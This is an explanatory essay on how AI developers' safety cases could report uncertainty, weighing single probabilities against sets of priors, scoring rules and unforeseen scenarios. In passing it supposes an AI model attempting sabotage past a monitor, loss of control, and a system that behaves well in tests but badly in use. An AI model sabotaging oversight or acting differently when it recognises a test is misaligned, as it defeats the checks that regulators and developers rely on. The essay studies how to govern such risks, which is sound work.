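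The combination rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming, and he says that none of them is always best. Experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and they have had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, so the new figures may be less accurate. But an expert's reliability may be easier to judge than the truth of her claim. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better rather than measure it more accurately, and he accepts that ordinary probability may turn out to be the best tool.

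Pearl, in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, finds that belief functions have difficulty representing incomplete knowledge, especially knowledge in the form of conditional sentences. The usual ways of encoding if-then rules lead to counterintuitive conclusions when an analyst chains the rules or reasons by cases. This matters particularly for safety cases because they contain many such rules, for example "if the model attempts sabotage, the monitor will detect it" and "if the monitor detects it, staff will shut the model down". A developer could still use Belief and Plausibility to describe the evidence for each claim, and use a set of priors to work out what the claims imply together.

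## Should a safety case report a set of priors? The argument, premise by premise

Publishing a set of priors takes more work than publishing one number. The developer has to collect the priors, and the regulator has to decide what to do when they disagree. Nobody appears to have argued in print that AI safety cases should use quasi-sure analysis for this, but the mathematics and the work on AI risk together suggest an argument with four premises:

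1. The evidence about catastrophic risk from AI does not single out one prior.
2. A reader cannot tell from a single probability which scenarios some priors exclude.
3. A regulator can act on a set of priors.
4. The set is non-dominated.

Premises 1 to 3 support reporting a set of priors. Only premise 4 gives a reason to use quasi-sure analysis, because if the set is dominated, a single measure already determines which events are polar.

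### Premise 1: the evidence does not single out one prior

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), by the philosopher Adam Elga, uses an example to show why many people find it implausible that a degree of belief should always be a single number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you consider how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. Nothing about the bag favours 54% over 18%. James Joyce holds that imprecise *credences* (degrees of belief) are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Peter Walley likewise thinks probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information.

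Joyce also distinguishes the weight of evidence from its balance. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. A probability of 1/2 for heads seems right for both, but much more evidence supports it for the first coin. A Bayesian can reply that a single prior already captures the difference. If she starts with a uniform prior for each coin's bias, a head on the next toss raises her probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the tested coin, and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested one. This is a good reply, but readers see the difference only if she publishes the whole prior and not just the 0.5.

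A single prior also cannot justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, yet many people have such preferences. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. A maxmin chooser who admits every possible mix of blue and yellow can have both preferences, because the lowest probability is 1/3 for red but 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" but 1/3 for "red or yellow".

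The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another explanation, by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. People may suspect that whoever offers them a bet has an advantage, and a single prior that includes this suspicion can produce the same choices. A regulator reading a safety case has a similar reason for suspicion, because the developer chose the evidence in it.

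Elga thinks that perfectly rational credences are always sharp. He considers two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. You know that you will be offered A and then B, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to reject both. Nobody with a sharp credence would reject both, because A is attractive whenever the probability of H is below 60%, and B whenever it is above 40%.

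Suppose that your credence in H is the interval from 10% to 80%. The expected gain from A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and the expected gain from B from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for imprecise credences allow you to reject each bet, and therefore both. You could avoid this by using the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you, which is as arbitrary as a sharp credence. You could also adopt a rule that anyone who rejects A must accept B. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not anyone has offered you A.

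Elga later accepted that his argument does not work against the maxmin rule. He credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin chooser who thinks ahead knows that if she rejects A, she will also reject B, because its lowest expected gain is −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5 while the pair guarantees $5. She therefore accepts both. Elga adds that this rule sometimes requires paying to avoid information, as in the example of the coin and the hidden flaw.

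Even if Elga were right about sharp credences, premise 1 could still be true. He says that the same evidence may permit more than one sharp credence, so four perfectly rational reviewers could each hold a different sharp prior. The set would then describe the panel rather than any one reviewer's state of mind.

The developer could accept this and still publish an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives one reason not to, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose one reviewer gives each of two safeguards a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the failures independent. Under the average, each safeguard fails with probability 1/2, but both fail with probability 5/18 rather than 1/4, so the failures are no longer independent, although both reviewers agreed that they were. However, someone who doesn't know which reviewer is right should treat one failure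 as evidence for the more pessimistic reviewer, and so should raise the probability that the other safeguard fails from 1/2 to 5/9.

Averaging has a more serious problem when reviewers also disagree about how bad an outcome would be. Suppose a release has a benefit of 2. One reviewer gives failure a probability of 0.1 and a harm of 10, and another gives it a probability of 0.001 and a harm of 1,000. Both calculate an expected harm of 1 and would release. But multiplying the average probability, 0.0505, by the average harm, 505, gives an expected harm of about 25.5, so a regulator who used both averages would overrule a unanimous panel. The reviewers agree only because their differences over probability and harm cancel out, which a regulator would want to know before trusting either the agreement or the average.

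In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI developers' frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none provided for assigning any probabilities. They want developers to quantify their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to show high uncertainty where understanding is poor. A set of priors meets the first demand because every reviewer still gives numbers. It also helps with the second, because a reader can see high uncertainty more easily from four differing estimates than from their average.

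### Premise 2: a single probability does not show who excludes what

The four reviewers' average probability for loss of control is 0.00275, which doesn't show that two of them rule it out. Someone may object that those two should not have ruled it out.

*Regularity* is the principle that every scenario a person can conceive of should get a positive probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a version of it *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so no warning sign that Reviewer B considered possible could change her mind about loss of control. Under regularity, her zero is an error, and the developer should ask her to correct it before publishing anything.

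Regularity cannot hold everywhere, because on a continuous scale of severity a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many exact values. Some philosophers have tried to save the principle with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Timothy Williamson argues against this. Let x be the probability that a fair coin tossed forever always lands heads. The tosses from the second one onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, so they too are all heads with probability x. The whole series is heads only if the first toss and all the rest are heads, so x = x/2. The only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed. Some of Williamson's critics deny that the two series must have equal probabilities.

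This does not help Reviewer B. Her list has only five outcomes (misuse, an accident, loss of control, a physics disaster and no catastrophe), and anyone can give all five a positive probability. She must instead argue that her zero comes from the structure of a model. A volatility band excludes every path outside it. Similarly, if a model of accidents includes no way for an AI system to acquire outside computing power, it excludes any disaster that requires that power. B has calculated what follows from her model, though she may not be certain that the model is right.

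She could replace the zero with a small number, but her model gives no basis for choosing one. If the worst loss of control would kill 8 billion people, a probability of one in a million per year adds 8,000 expected annual deaths, and one in a billion adds 8. Reporting that her model contains no route to this outcome is more informative, because a regulator can then check whether a route exists.

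Premise 2 holds despite the objection because it does not depend on exact zeros. If B had written one in a trillion, the average would hide almost the same disagreement. For each scenario, a developer could list the reviewers who consider it negligible and say whether each estimated a small probability or used a model that omits the scenario. Regularity is a good reason to question both kinds of answer before relying on them.

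### Premise 3: a regulator can act on a set

Regulators and engineers already use ranges and worst cases, such as EFSA's probability bounds and the engineers' verdicts of "safe", "unsafe" and "undecided". An added difficulty with frontier AI is that people on both sides care a great deal about the verdict.

Suppose a fifth reviewer joins the panel and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.9. The worst case rises from 0.013 to 0.9, so under the maxmin rule this reviewer alone determines the outcome. The average also rises, from about 0.005 to 0.18. Conversely, a developer can make the system pass by leaving out Reviewer C.

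Collman and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to understate risk, because an honest total would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. They infer this from gaps in the published frameworks and do not show that anyone altered an estimate. But a developer that chose the reviewers after deciding to release could report all their priors accurately and still produce what Feakins and colleagues call paper safety.

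The best protection is to publish the rules for admitting priors before anyone gives an estimate. An outside body could choose the reviewers. The rules could require each reviewer to describe a route to harm or explain why there is none, and bar the developer from dropping anyone who had met the requirements. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can assess such arguments using internal material, although Anthropic kept a veto over publication of one review.

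The rules could also require priors to fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article mentions proposals to discard priors that made the evidence extremely improbable. For example, a regulator might drop any hypothesis about the harm rate that makes the test record less than 1/100 as probable as the best-fitting hypothesis does. After 1,000 independent harmless trials, this would exclude every constant rate above about 0.46% per trial. It would not exclude the hypothesis that the system behaves well in tests and badly in use, which predicts the same harmless record. So the rule removes some extreme priors but leaves the ones that matter most if models can recognise tests.

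Suppose the admissible probabilities still run from 0.0002 to 0.9 even after this. The unanimity rule then gives no verdict. The philosopher Jon Williamson considers such paralysis a flaw in imprecise probability, while its defenders reply that it correctly represents options nobody can rank. A regulator still has to decide, and since a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, the system is not released without a verdict. This default makes the set usable but gives a great deal of power to whoever holds the most pessimistic admissible prior.

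### Ranking the priors by confidence

A sharp boundary around the set can seem as arbitrary as a sharp probability. For example, it may be hard to justify including a prior that gives catastrophe a probability of 0.013 but excluding one that gives it 0.014. Analysts could use a set of sets, but its boundary would raise the same problem. Williamson thinks it best to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the choice of where to stop is practical, and that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires.

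Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) offers a way to avoid depending on one boundary. Hill's decision-maker has a series of sets of priors, each containing the one before. She is more confident in a claim that holds throughout a larger set. The stakes of a decision determine the set to which she applies the maxmin rule. Suppose a regulator ranks the four reviewers' priors this way and keeps the limit at 0.005 throughout.

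| Decision | Reviewers whose priors count | Highest probability of catastrophe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial inside the company | B and D | 0.002 | Pass |
| Release to a few customers | A, B and D | 0.0035 | Pass |
| Public release | All four | 0.013 | Fail |

C's prior now blocks the public release but not the trial. The regulator has to justify both the ranking and the link between the stakes and the sets of priors, and should do so before seeing the estimates. An earlier proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin is similar. It gives each prior a degree of reliability, drops those that are not reliable enough, and applies maxmin to the rest.

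Hill's approach helps most with decisions made in stages. It helps less with the final decision about a possible catastrophe, because it uses the largest set of priors when the stakes are highest. An extreme prior in that set would still determine the decision, so the regulator needs rules for which priors to admit.

### Can anyone reward an honest set?

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score that depends on her forecast and on what happens. The quadratic rule penalises a forecast q by (1 − q)² if the event occurs and by q² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5 or 0.7. A rule is *strictly proper* if, as here, the honest report always has a better expected score than any other.

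In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper rule with a real-valued score exists for imprecise forecasts. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version that is easy to follow. It requires an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every prior in the forecaster's set. Suppose Ann's set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Her honest report, the whole interval, must then do at least as well as a report of "0.6" even when evaluated under a probability of 0.6. Suppose Ben believes the probability is exactly 0.6. He evaluates reports under 0.6 alone, so he loses nothing by reporting Ann's interval, and the rule gives him no incentive to report 0.6 instead.

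Joyce holds both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised form of the 2012 theorem to argue that nobody can maintain both. For a regulator, the theorem means that no fixed payment scheme of this kind can make it strictly best for a reviewer to report her true interval.

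Singh and colleagues avoid the result by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a reviewer's true interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and the regulator announces that it will score the midpoint. The reviewer then gets the same score for reporting 0.1 to 0.3, 0 to 0.4, or exactly 0.2. Suppose instead the regulator announces only that, after the report, it will choose a random weight w and score the number (1 − w) × lower end + w × upper end. The reviewer wants this number to be right for every possible w, and only her true interval achieves that.

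The method works only if the reviewer judges her own interval with the weight that the regulator draws. A reviewer who always judges by the worst case might still prefer to misreport. Singh and colleagues also change the rules to allow an infinite penalty for a set only if *every* prior in it gave probability zero to what happened, whereas a single probability can incur one only if it was itself zero. A reviewer can therefore include a sceptical prior without risking an infinite loss.

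Scoring rules are of limited use for catastrophes, even with single probabilities. A reviewer who believes that the probability is 0.001 but reports zero raises her expected quadratic penalty by only 0.000001. If the event has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year, she will almost certainly never see it happen, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to score her report. The impossibility theorem is therefore a weak reason to prefer a single probability here. With either format, a regulator could score reviewers on more frequent events, such as test results and minor incidents, but reviewers who predict those well might not predict catastrophes well.

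Premise 3 is true only under two conditions. A regulator can act on a set of priors if someone else controls who contributes to it and the regulator chooses a decision rule in advance. Otherwise, a set is at least as easy to manipulate as an average, although readers can see which priors it contains.

### Premise 4: the set is non-dominated

As Epstein and Ji note, any finite or countable set of priors has a dominating measure, and so does any set of priors over a short list of scenarios. The four reviewers' priors are dominated for both reasons, and premise 4 is false for any safety case that reports a few people's estimates for a few kinds of catastrophe.

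Its defender can point to larger sets. If Reviewer C knows only the range of possible severities, her set may include a separate prior for each exact value. If the harm rate is constant but unknown, each possible rate has its own class of infinite records. If an engineer knows only that average severity is at most 0.001, his set must include, for each exact severity, a prior that gives it some probability. All three sets are non-dominated and could appear in a safety case.

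Decisions that depend on this are harder to find. When we counted deaths in whole numbers, C's set became dominated, but her worst case stayed at 80 million expected deaths per year. Markov's inequality gives the engineer's bound without quasi-sure analysis. Endless records matter only to claims about an endless future, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for only one year of improvements to a model. Even the assessor who thinks a system may be perfect bases her conclusions on a finite number of tests.

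The mathematics could matter for problems like one in finance, where a trader needs a single strategy that reacts to a continuously moving price and covers an option's payoff under every volatility in the band. The nearest equivalent in AI might be an automatic shutdown rule that has to keep harm below a limit under every prior. The comparison would work only if the developer had a signal that tracks the danger, could respond at every moment, and knew a bound on how fast the danger can grow. Computers record signals at separate moments and to a finite number of digits, so the real scenario space would still be finite. A continuous model could be a convenient approximation, as it is in finance, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

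Large finite sets of priors still have one of the difficulties. Suppose a set has one prior for each whole number of deaths from 1,000 to 8 billion, and each prior gives probability 0.01 to a loss of control with exactly that many deaths. The equal-weight average dominates this set and gives each exact number a probability of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹², but one prior gives that number a probability about 8 billion times as high. A developer who called an outcome negligible based on the average would be badly wrong about the prior that gives it 0.01. Reporting the upper probability solves this and requires no new mathematics.

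A weaker recommendation does not depend on premise 4. A safety case that uses numbers should list each admissible prior, along with the lowest and highest probability for each scenario and the worst-case expected harm. It should also record who excludes each scenario and why, how the priors were chosen, and which decision rule the regulator will apply. The developer can also report the average. This format takes from quasi-sure analysis only the distinction between events that every prior excludes and events that only some exclude.

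### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

The argument so far applies only to scenarios in the scenario space. A catastrophe that nobody has thought of, and that no broader entry covers, lies outside the space, like the die landing on its edge. It is not even a polar event, so a quasi-sure limit on harm does not cover it. Adding reviewers helps only if one of them extends the list of scenarios.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø study how beliefs should change when the list grows because people discover new actions or new consequences. A new consequence can add scenarios. A new action splits old scenarios according to what that action would lead to. In both cases, their axioms imply that the relative probabilities of the old events stay the same. They call this *reverse Bayesianism* because ordinary Bayesian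 updating removes scenarios and scales up the probabilities of the rest, whereas here the person adds scenarios and scales down the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose Reviewer C learns of a new kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems from several developers cause harm that none of them could cause alone. She gives it a probability of 0.05 and multiplies her other probabilities by 0.95.

| Outcome | C's probability before | C's probability after |
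|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Accident | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| Loss of control | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| Physics disaster | 0 | 0 |
| New scenario | Not on the list | 0.05 |
| No catastrophe | 0.987 | 0.93765 |

An accident is still twice as probable as misuse, but the total probability of any catastrophe has risen from 0.013 to about 0.062. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the 0.05, which accounts for most of the new total. It also leaves the probability of an event at zero if it was zero before.

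The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefansson have questioned whether the old ratios should always stay the same. If C learns of an attack that makes a system appear to malfunction, she may decide that many events she would have called accidents are really misuse. This discovery changes the ratio between two scenarios already on her list.

Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they cannot yet describe, and who assign a probability to the discovery and a utility to its unknown consequence. In a safety case, that consequence would go in a row for "anything else". Collman and colleagues similarly say that developers should include unknown unknowns in their numerical estimates. They criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood the risk well enough. A known scenario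 can have its own row, however uncertain its probability. The catch-all row covers what remains, and because nobody knows what that is, a reviewer cannot easily justify a limit on its severity.

Sharp credences don't solve this problem. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sides with Elga and on that basis dismisses an argument that unawareness leaves altruists with no impartial reason to prefer one action to another. That argument may depend on imprecise probabilities, but a reviewer with a single sharp prior can still leave a catastrophe off her list.

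Past surprises give some evidence about how incomplete a list is. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry separates "Known" risks, which an organisation has documented, from "Unknown" ones, and investigates accidents and near misses to move risks from the second category to the first. An AI developer could keep similar records and use a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. With 40 recorded incidents and 6 types seen only once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. This assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how severe a new type would be. But a developer with an estimate of 15% would struggle to justify putting zero in the catch-all row.
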